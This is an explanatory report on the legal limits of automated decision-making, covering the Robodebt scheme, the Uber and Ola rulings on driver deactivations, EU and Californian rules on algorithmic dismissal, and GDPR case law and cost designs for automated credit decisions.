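Hours after the phone call on 22 January, Withnell sent Golightly a revised description of the measure that did not mention averaging or legislative change. Social Services asked for the point about legislation to be restored, and it was. On 20 February, Morrison signed a minute agreeing to further development of the proposal. The minute included Social Services' advice that legislative change would be needed.

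A week later, on 27 February, Withnell told two Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not use averaging. He then had his staff rewrite the draft for Cabinet. They replaced a passage about distributing income equally over the period of employment with the assurance that "the new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". They again marked on the checklist that no legislation was required.

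Some Social Services staff still had doubts. On 4 March, one of the department's lawyers advised that the wider package that included the scheme would clearly require at least some amendments to the law. The next day, a Social Services official asked Human Services to say this in the proposal, but Human Services did not. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, that official and a senior colleague changed their minds during March and concluded that the law did not need to change.

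The Expenditure Review Committee, the Cabinet committee that decides on budget measures, approved the proposal on 25 March 2015, along with 50 others from the social services portfolio. The prime minister's department had supported it, but the Department of Finance had not. The measure was expected to recover more than A$1 billion from over 850,000 cases. According to LSJ, the Royal Commission found that the proposal did not disclose the intended use of averaging or mention any legal impediment.

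It is less clear who wanted to avoid legislation. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, testified that Golightly had told her Morrison wanted to avoid it. Morrison denied this under oath, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission believed him. Payne's notes of a call with Golightly on 2 February include the question of what they could do without legislating.

### What the government collected and repaid

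In late 2016, Human Services was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. It kept using averaging until 2019, despite public criticism and tribunal decisions that questioned the method's legality. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of it did not comply with social security law. That November, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and cut every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

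Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Of these, 381,000 paid a total of more than A$750 million, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

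The government had to refund what it had collected on these debts, so the debts raised no money. It also paid about A$112 million in compensation under the 2020 settlement. In September 2025, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced a further settlement of A$475 million, subject to court approval. The two settlements total about A$587 million. The government also had to pay for running the scheme, lawyers and a Royal Commission with a budget of about A$30 million.

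The A$1.2 billion forecast and the repayments do not cover exactly the same debts, because the forecast was a gross figure for the original backlog and the government later expanded the scheme. Even so, a measure meant to bring in over a billion dollars lost hundreds of millions on its averaged debts. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, also wrote of families receiving debt notices at Christmas, young people driven to despair, and an account of a young man's suicide.

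The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. The anti-corruption commission found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015. It found that Wilson had also engaged in serious corrupt conduct, by intentionally misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because key admissions they had made were not admissible in criminal proceedings.

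### Two new rules for policy proposals

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, several of them about the documents Cabinet uses to make decisions. Recommendation 15.1 would require every new policy proposal to state whether it needs legislative change to be lawfully implemented, which is a separate question from whether it needs legislation to authorise the spending. Recommendation 15.2 would require any internal or external legal advice on whether implementation needs legislative change to accompany the proposal whenever it goes to other agencies or Cabinet ministers as part of a budget submission.

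The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) lists both recommendations as implemented, but only the first was implemented as the Royal Commission wrote it. Departments must now state whether a proposal needs legislative change, or that they have not been able to determine this. The government accepted recommendation 15.2 only "in principle". It decided that short summaries of the legal issues would help ministers more than copies of the full advice.

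### Would the rules have stopped Robodebt?

Recommendation 15.1 would probably have changed little by itself, because the 2015 checklist already included a question about whether legislation was required. It might have prevented a misunderstanding of the advice government lawyers gave on 6 March 2015, that the spending needed no legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought Human Services officials might have misread this advice as meaning that the whole measure needed none. But the director who drafted the proposal testified that he knew the difference. He and his manager also honestly believed that averaging was lawful, because staff had used it before as a last resort, so they would have answered no to the new question too.

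Recommendation 15.2 would have been a bigger obstacle. Ministers and the Department of Finance would have received Social Services' advice with the proposal, and the advice contradicted the proposal's statement that no legislation was needed. Finance already opposed the measure and would have had good reason to ask about the contradiction.

However, the rule covers only advice that someone has asked for. In January 2015, Human Services' lawyers advised on online notices and on what the department could do if people failed to respond, but nobody had asked them whether averaging was lawful. When a staff member drafted that question on 22 January, the director told her to hold it because he thought the existing policy advice made them "very safe". The rule also gives officials who fear the answer another reason not to ask, because they must attach any advice they receive.

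Officials can also dismiss unwelcome advice by claiming that it does not apply. In 2017, Social Services gave the Ombudsman its 2014 legal advice but said it concerned a different, earlier proposal. The Royal Commission found that explanation false. The Ombudsman did not uncover the illegality, and the scheme continued for more than two years. Officials could have used Withnell's assurance that the revised proposal would not use averaging in the same way in 2015.

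Ministers might not have read the advice anyway, because the committee worked mainly from Finance's summaries and paid little attention to the attachments. The summary of legal issues that the government now requires is more likely to reach them, but its accuracy depends on the department that supplies it. Human Services described the calculation misleadingly and could have done the same with the legal position.

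Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light". Rules that rely on the proposing department's own account offer little protection against such conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that competent independent legal advice would very likely have prevented the scheme from being approved without a change in the law. It considers the Royal Commission's recommendations sufficient to prevent a repeat. The prime minister's department told it in February 2026 that recommendations 15.1 to 15.5 were in place.

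That seems optimistic. Recommendation 15.3 only requires a proposal to state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own legal service, has reviewed and agreed with any advice already given. It does not require a department to obtain independent advice. The full set of rules would probably have stopped officials who were merely mistaken, but may not have stopped Withnell from misleading his colleagues.

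Checking the savings estimate might have been a better safeguard against concealment. The rewritten proposal still promised to clean up the records of 866,857 people, supposedly without changing how the department calculated overpayments, even though its staff could investigate only about 30,000 cases a year. Recommendations 15.5 and 15.6 require departments to document the assumptions behind such savings and give them to Finance. If Finance had asked in 2015 how many hours of investigation the estimate allowed per case, it would probably have discovered that the department planned to skip the investigation.

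## Dismissing workers by algorithm

California has more than 800,000 ride-hail drivers, according to the Governor of California (2025). If fraud software flagged 1% of them each month and staff spent half an hour on each flag, the platforms would need 30 full-time posts for this work. A platform that lets the software close accounts by itself needs none of them. It also stops fraud sooner, because a cheating driver can carry on until the account is blocked.

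In Europe, Uber's systems checked for drivers who took unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they did not intend to complete, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. After a system flags a driver, someone still has to find out what happened, since the driver may have taken the detour because a road was closed. They also have to hear the driver's side, decide whether the conduct broke the contract, and choose between a warning, a suspension and permanent closure of the account, which platforms call deactivation. Platforms usually treat drivers as self-employed, but for someone who lives on this income, deactivation has much the same effect as dismissal.

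### Four Uber drivers in Amsterdam

Four drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. They argued that Uber had breached Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions.

Uber replied that people had made the decisions. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the process as Uber presented it. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, both had to agree before Uber closed an account.

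The district court accepted this account in 2021. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it for three of the four drivers. Uber had described a procedure but had not explained how its staff had influenced these decisions. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side, and Uber had not specified in its messages what they had done wrong.

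Uber said that its risk team in Kraków investigated every case by hand. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, the court found nothing to show that this work was much more than symbolic. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account. The court considered the interview enough to make real human involvement plausible.

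Uber had also refused to tell the drivers how it made the decisions, arguing that the information was a trade secret and would help people evade its fraud checks. The court held that these reasons did not justify giving the three drivers no explanation. Uber did not comply with the judgment, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

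### The Ola ruling

On the same day, the Court of Appeal ruled against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, in a case that drivers in the United Kingdom had brought over access to information. The drivers had asked about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and the way Ola allocated trips. WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on Ola reports that the company had wrongly refused to answer, and that its answer had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it.

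In the Uber and Ola rulings, the court treated fraud scores, ride allocation and pricing as automated decision-making, along with deactivation. In 2021 the district court had already classified Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions, according to *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. A platform therefore cannot assume that it avoids Article 22 by docking a driver's pay instead of closing the account.

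### The test for real human involvement

The Uber ruling suggests that, for each worker it dismisses, the company must be able to show what a person examined and how this could have changed the result. A protocol that requires staff to investigate does not prove that they did, even if two of them have to agree. BDK Advokati concludes that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, must use all the relevant data, and must give the worker a real chance to respond before the decision.

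An interview is good evidence that a reviewer was involved, but it does not prove that the reviewer listened, since a company could phone every driver and still dismiss them all. A record of how often reviewers clear flagged drivers, with their reasons, would be more convincing. If reviewers never clear anyone, either the software makes no mistakes or the reviewers are only confirming its output.

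For dismissals, the test rules out a thirty-second review like the one in the claims-office example, because nobody can read the trip records, contact the driver and consider the answer in that time.

### Suspensions count too

A platform that tries to satisfy the court by having staff decide on permanent closures can still be fined for letting software suspend accounts. Uber says it divided decisions this way in cases of suspected fraud. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €824,990,000, partly because of these suspensions.

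*Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, explains that the authority counted Uber's temporary suspensions of drivers for suspected fraud as automated decisions. No person took part in them, and blocked drivers could not earn. The authority reached the same conclusion about temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. It also found that Uber had not informed drivers adequately.

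Uber is appealing the fine. It says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and denies that it ever automated permanent deactivation. It ended the automated fraud suspensions in 2021 and deactivations based on ratings in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). The fine may be reduced or annulled. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* cites an analysis from May 2026 that found that close to 40% of the value of announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

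Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Reviewing each case for two hours at €40 an hour would have cost about €10,000 in total, so Uber could have saved little by leaving people out of those decisions. There were probably many more fraud suspensions, so most of the saving would have come from them.

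### What the Platform Work Directive reserves for people

The EU has since written a stricter rule for platforms. Under Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule also protects self-employed workers. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for consent or contractual necessity.

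The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection matters if a manager has an automation target, because every override makes the target harder to reach.

A platform must give its reasons in writing no later than the day a suspension or termination takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. A business case therefore needs to include staff for these reviews as well as for the original decisions.

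Software may still monitor work and help detect fraud, but the directive bars it from processing some data, such as data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. States often miss such deadlines, so a platform needs to check the law in each country where it operates. If a state is late, workers generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, though they still have their GDPR rights.

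### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 947 (SB 947) on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers private and public employers of any size. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee, and if it "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision.

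The law does not define "primarily relies". In *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects early disputes to centre on that phrase. To corroborate the output, the reviewer can use the data behind it or other information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

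An employer that primarily relied on a system must tell the employee so in writing when it announces the decision. The notice must confirm that a person corroborated the output and name someone who can answer questions. The employee can also ask for a description of their data that the system used.

The June 2026 version of the bill went further than the final law. It covered independent contractors and deactivation, and it required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 947* (2026). Uber and Lyft were among the bill's registered opponents. The final law protects only employees, so it does not cover most of the 800,000 drivers.

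The move from investigation to corroboration also weakens employees' protection. A reviewer may now be able to comply by checking just the data the system used. That can catch a mistake in the system's reasoning, but probably not a mistake in the data. The Dutch parking officers had this problem when they approved fines from photographs that did not show a disabled parking card.

### Objections from employers and workers

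A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the June version of the bill would regulate even low-risk uses of automated systems, impose heavy compliance costs and expose small employers to lawsuits over any misstep. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 for similar reasons, objecting to notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and to limits on the use of customer ratings.

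Much of this objection does not apply to the final law, because its review and notice duties cover only discipline and dismissal. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for such a decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A cautious employer will therefore document a review whenever a score played any part in the decision.

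The unions that sponsored the bill and their allies cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers. Of those managers, 20% let it make final decisions without human input. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* reports that Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, praised the final law as an example to other states, although it had lost its protections for gig workers.

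Others who want stronger protection for workers are less satisfied. An article in the National Law Review criticises the law's enforcement, which depends mainly on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. A separate law lets employees sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf, but they cannot recover lost wages or damages for emotional distress.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. A two-hour review at $40 an hour costs $80, so based on that penalty alone, an employer would save money by skipping reviews if it expected to pay for fewer than 16% of violations. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, which makes skipping reviews riskier, but the financial pressure to comply is still far weaker than under the GDPR, which allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

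### A design that keeps people in the decision

Suppose a platform's fraud software raises 24,000 flags a year. If staff spend 15 minutes reading each flag and fully investigate 1,200 of them for two and a half hours each, they need 9,000 hours, or about 5.6 posts. A business case for letting the software close accounts by itself would count all 5.6 posts as savings.

A lawful design can still save some of them. The software ranks the flags and drops the weakest 60% without involving staff, leaving those drivers' accounts untouched. This is a form of approve-only automation, since the software can only clear drivers. Staff read the other 9,600 flags and decide whether to close the case, suspend the account or investigate. If they still need 1,200 full investigations, the work takes 5,400 hours, or about 3.4 posts. The platform keeps 40% of the saving it had hoped for.

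**The number of reviewers has to keep pace with the number of flags.** If flags double and the number of reviewers does not, each case gets half as much time, and review may become symbolic again. The platform could hire more reviewers or raise the threshold for a flag. If it does neither, flags that nobody has time to read should lapse without a penalty. Under Robodebt, by contrast, people who failed to answer received a debt. Allegations of violence or dangerous driving are an exception, and reviewers should read them first.

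**Suspension needs its own decision and deadline.** A reviewer can suspend an account on less evidence than a dismissal requires, provided the suspension ends automatically unless someone extends it. The platform must then complete a full investigation, including an interview, before any dismissal. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about 5.5 posts, which is more than twice the 3,600 hours the platform still saves. A platform that promises to block suspected fraud within minutes has to pay for that staffing, combine it with other work, or let some cases wait until morning.

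**Reviewers need evidence that they can check.** The California committee's analysis mentions a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some wrongly lost bonuses. The safety score alone would have given a reviewer no reason to object, but the video could have shown the other car. In a fraud case, the reviewer needs the route, the traffic conditions and the driver's explanation, because nobody can check a "fraud probability" of 93% on its own.

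Low ratings are harder to check. A reviewer who recalculates a driver's average confirms only the arithmetic. California lets reviewers use relevant online customer reviews as corroboration, so an employer could confirm customers' scores with the same customers' comments. Evidence the ratings do not already contain, such as trip records or a supervisor's observations, would be better.

The platform should record what each reviewer examined, what the worker replied and why the reviewer made the decision. Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it could not supply this kind of evidence, and California's law puts the burden of proof on the employer. The record also shows how many flagged workers the reviewers clear, which the platform needs to know to judge how well the software works.

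### Which automation targets survive

| Step | Platform under EU rules | Employer of employees in California |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and ranking suspicious cases | Software, within limits on data | Software, within limits on its use |
| Dropping a weak flag | Software | Software |
| Suspending a worker | A person | A person, if the suspension is disciplinary |
| Dismissing a worker | A person | A person, who must corroborate the output if the employer primarily relies on it |

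Under these rules, a platform can keep a target to find fraud faster or to reduce the time staff spend on false alarms, but not a target to dismiss workers without staff involvement. It might be able to keep a target to cut the risk team by a fixed number of posts, but only if it has first worked out how many cases will still reach the team.

Current and former employees of Meta allege in a lawsuit that the company used AI systems to score, rank and select people for layoffs, according to ITPro. If a manager merely approves dismissing everyone below a cut-off in a ranking, the ranking determines who loses their job. The design above avoids this by using the ranking only to choose which files a person opens.

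In Europe, automation targets may be at risk even for work that nobody expects people to do. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a class action over automated pay and ride allocation, the claimants argue that both breach Article 22 and that no exception applies. A platform can have people review 1,200 dismissals a year, but reviewing every ride offer would be impractical. If the claim succeeds, Uber will therefore have to change how its software sets pay and allocates rides.

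## Fully automated credit decisions

Online lenders compete on speed, and many promise an answer in seconds. No employee can assess an application that fast, so a lender that makes this promise has to automate the decision fully. In the EU, the lender may be able to use one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, whereas a platform has no exception that would let software dismiss a worker.

### From application to refusal

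Suppose a customer applies on her phone for a loan of €2,000 and enters her income, rent and debts. The lender's software sends her details to a credit agency, which returns a score that estimates how likely she is to repay. The software then decides without anyone at the lender or the agency reading her application. If her score is above the lender's threshold and she can afford the instalments, she gets an offer, often at an interest rate that also depends on the score. If her score is below the threshold, the software rejects the application.

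SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, bases an applicant's score largely on how other people behave. It assigns her to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that she will behave as they do, according to Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention*.

The threshold depends on what the lender earns and loses. If a repaid loan earns €200 and a default costs €1,800, lending breaks even at a default risk of 10%. The lender therefore refuses a group with a 12% risk, although 88 of every 100 people in it would have repaid. The software is working as intended, but a person reviewing the individual files might find some of these good customers. Without that review, the lender will not discover them, because it only sees whether approved borrowers repay.

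### When a score is already a decision

A German applicant, called OQ in the court papers, failed to get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined how it calculated scores. It treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret and argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which took no action, and then went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether Article 22 applied to SCHUFA.

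The SCHUFA dispute was about whether producing a credit score counts as a decision. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, nobody disputed that refusing credit is serious enough for Article 22 or that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* in case C-634/21 (7 December 2023) held that an agency's calculation of a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of German lending. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports that banks refused loans to consumers with insufficient scores "in almost all cases", so the agency's calculation had in practice settled the result before the bank acted.

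The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, which the bank could not give because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The agency knew, but would not have to explain to the applicant a decision it had not made.

The agency now needs its own exception to produce such scores, and it owes applicants the safeguards that come with the exception. The lender cannot avoid the problem by having a clerk click "refuse" whenever the score is low, because the score is then already the decision. If the lender's software applies the threshold, the lender is also making an automated decision, so both companies may need an exception for the same refusal. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions*, the Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in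 principle, which applies whether or not the applicant invokes it, so the companies cannot wait for a complaint.

Under the ruling, a credit agency's legal position now depends on what its customers do. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants below a certain score, while another reviews such applicants' accounts and lends to a third of them. The same score may be an automated decision at the first bank but only information at the second. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so a lender should at least know how often it refuses applicants below its cutoff before it chooses a design.

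### What a refused applicant can ask

In the second case, C-203/22, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had automatically assessed the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The customer's score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the score did not explain the refusal.

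On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation sufficient to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but it does not have to disclose its algorithm (CDBF, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*). Providing a formula would not satisfy the duty, because few applicants could use it. The Court suggested telling applicants how different data would have changed the result. For example, a refused customer might learn that she would have passed with one missed payment instead of three.

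A company can still claim that part of the explanation is a trade secret. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that the company must then show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides what the applicant may see. The company therefore cannot issue a blanket refusal, as Uber tried to do with its drivers in Amsterdam.

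The judgment means that a project has to store, for each refusal, the score, the data behind it and the threshold in force that day. It also affects the choice of model, because a lender can explain a refusal to the applicant only if it can work out why its software refused them.

### Three exceptions and what remains

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

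The second exception requires a law with suitable safeguards, so a lender cannot create it for itself. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's credit scoring provision was compatible with the GDPR. The law firm Michalsons notes that the CJEU sent that question back to the Wiesbaden court.

Consent is more within the lender's control, but it has to be freely given. If the lender turns away everyone who declines automation, applicants have no real choice, so the lender needs staff who can assess those applications manually. It should also make sure the consent covers the agency's scoring as well as the lender's own software.

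Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant keeps the right to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The employee who answers her must be able to change the result, as in the dismissal cases. All three exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A lender that reads bank transactions could easily pick up such data from payments to a clinic or a church.

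The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) adds a similar right for consumer loans, and national laws were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the assessment and the decision. The right also covers partly automated decisions, so a lender needs staff for these reviews even if Article 22 does not apply. The AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, will also apply from December 2027.

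### Is automation necessary for a loan?

The contract exception covers a lender's automated decision only if that decision is "necessary" for the contract. This may be hard to show, because banks granted loans for centuries without software and staff could still decide every application today. The SCHUFA judgment did not settle whether automation can be necessary for lending, because the Wiesbaden court had asked about other points.

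Lenders can answer that the contract on offer is an instant loan, which staff cannot provide. They can also argue that manual assessment costs too much for small contracts. If it takes 15 minutes at €40 an hour, it costs €10, a month's revenue from the Austrian phone contract. A company that had to pay this for each applicant might stop serving doubtful ones. Software also applies the same rule to everyone, while a tired or prejudiced loan officer may not.

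Digital rights groups object that a company could then make automation necessary through the way it designs its service. In an interview with Vorniceanu (2026) in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi argued that if the test is based on the service's design rather than on whether automation is objectively indispensable, automation becomes lawful simply because the business model depends on it.

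That objection is strong where the lender's only reason is its own promise of speed. Necessity is also harder to argue for refusals than for approvals. A customer at a checkout benefits from being approved instantly. If she is refused, a fast answer lets her try another lender sooner, but many people would probably accept a day's wait for a chance that someone will reverse the decision. A lender could therefore plausibly defend automatic approval of small loans as necessary, but not automatic refusal.

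The agency has a further difficulty because it usually has no contract with the applicant. Article 22 refers to a contract between the applicant and "a data controller", meaning an organisation that determines how and why personal data are used. An agency can argue that the lender's contract counts, but a lender would be unwise to make its whole project depend on that reading.

### The looser British rule

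Lenders in the United Kingdom no longer have to consider whether full automation is necessary for most credit decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. A lender may now rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its legitimate interests, to make significant decisions solely by software. The stricter approach still applies mainly to decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data.

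The applicant must still receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British lender can therefore refuse an application without involving staff, but, like a lender in the EU, it needs people to handle challenges. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee merely clicks to confirm it.

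The legal position of British credit agencies is less clear. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU gave it after Brexit. A lender that operates in both markets could run a single system with a separate route for refusals in each. This costs more to build than one route but avoids applying British rules to customers in Germany.

### The EU's unfinished amendment

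In November 2025, the European Commission proposed settling the argument about necessity in lenders' favour. Under its version of Article 22 of the GDPR, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal would also replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which they are allowed.

Business groups welcomed the clarification. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban and making automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026) also criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

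The Council's first draft dropped the change to Article 22, but its second draft, in April 2026, restored part of it. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on that draft, explains that the article would remain a prohibition with the same three exceptions. The clarification about necessity moved to recital 38, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's binding articles.

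Recital 38 of the Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would let a company automate a decision even when a human could make it. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one. A lender might then have to explain why it reads a year of bank transactions when a repayment history predicts defaults just as well.

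This wording would help lenders considerably, but less than a change to the article itself, because courts use recitals to interpret a law's binding text, not to override it. A lender would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract. That is easy for a credit check before a loan but harder for, say, an automatic cut to the credit limit of a customer who has always paid.

None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The European Parliament had yet to agree its own position, which Rudl expected in February. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the whole package (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Final negotiations can begin only after Parliament has a position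 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until those negotiations succeed and the amendment takes effect, lenders must comply with Article 22 as it stands.

Many governments also complained that the Commission had not assessed the package's impact, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). Their main concerns were the definition of personal data and the rules on cookies, but an assessment would have been useful for Article 22 too. Lenders say automation widens access to credit, while consumer groups fear unfair refusals. An estimate of how many refusals staff now reverse would have helped to test both claims.

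### Three designs and their costs

A hypothetical lender receives 100,000 applications a year, of which 70,000 pass its score threshold. Staff cost €40 an hour and take 15 minutes to assess an application in full. A challenge takes them 30 minutes, because they have to hear the applicant and explain the result. The table leaves out software costs, which are similar in the three automated designs.

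| Design | Time to an answer | Yearly cost of people and extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Staff decide everything | Hours or days | €1,000,000 |
| Software decides, staff handle challenges from 10% of those refused | Seconds, then days for a challenge | €60,000 |
| Software weighs the score with other data, staff handle the same share of challenges | Seconds or minutes, then days for a challenge | €80,000 |
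| Software approves, staff decide possible refusals | Seconds for 70%, hours or days for 30% | €300,000 |

**Relying on an exception** lets the lender keep its promise of an instant answer, but the cost depends on how many people object. If 40% of those refused ask for a person, the challenge team costs €240,000. At 50%, it costs as much as having staff decide all the possible refusals. The lender cannot reduce the number by hiding the form, because a right that applicants cannot find protects them little. If the lender relies on consent and 5% of applicants decline automation, staff must also assess those 5,000 applications, which costs another €50,000.

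The company cannot tell much about how many refusals were wrong from a low number of challenges, because refused applicants may try another lender instead. It should have staff reassess a random sample of refusals, or lend small amounts to a few applicants just below the threshold and see how many repay.

**Making the score one factor among several** mainly helps the agency. In the table, the lender pays €1 each for bank-account data on the 30,000 applicants with low scores and approves 5,000 of them. Because it no longer refuses almost everyone with a low score, it can better argue that it does not draw strongly on the score. But its own software still makes the decision alone, so Article 22 still applies to the lender, however many factors the software uses. The lender must still use an exception and staff the challenge route, though the extra data may make its decisions more accurate.

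If employees weigh the factors themselves, the decision is no longer solely automated. But if they do this for every application, the lender's cost is back at €1,000,000.

**Sending refusals to staff** means that 30% of applicants no longer get an instant answer. The reviews take 7,500 hours a year, or about 4.7 posts, which still saves 70% of the original staff cost. This is approve-only automation, like the supermarkets' age checks. The reviewers need information beyond the score, such as recent payslips or an explanation for a missed payment.

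This design can earn back its cost. With the loan figures above, an applicant whose true default risk is 4% brings an expected profit of €120. If the reviewers find 2,500 such people among the 30,000, or one in twelve, the profit covers the reviewers' wages. Before building anything, a lender can test whether reviewers reach that rate on a few hundred past refusals, although it would have to estimate those applicants' default risk because it does not know who would have repaid.

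Automatic approvals need some legal care too, since Verfassungsblog counts granting credit, as well as refusing it, among the decisions that Article 22 covers. Asking applicants to consent to an automated decision works well here, because the lender already has staff to assess applications from those who decline. The software also should not present refusals as approvals. If a customer asks for €2,000 at 8% interest and the software offers €500 at 19%, the lender should treat the offer as a possible refusal and have a person review it.

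Under current EU law, this last design is the safest of the three automated ones for a lender. The first is easier to justify legally in Britain, but a lender that uses it may still lose good customers.

### Why not build for the new law?

A lender might be tempted to approve a fully automated system now, expecting the EU amendment to make it lawful by launch. If only 10% of refused applicants object, the business case would show €240,000 more in annual savings than for a system that sends refusals to staff.

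That expectation is uncertain, because the Council has already changed its position on Article 22 once and Parliament may alter the amendment again. The supermarkets also got a change in the law, but it didn't cover the age estimation they wanted.

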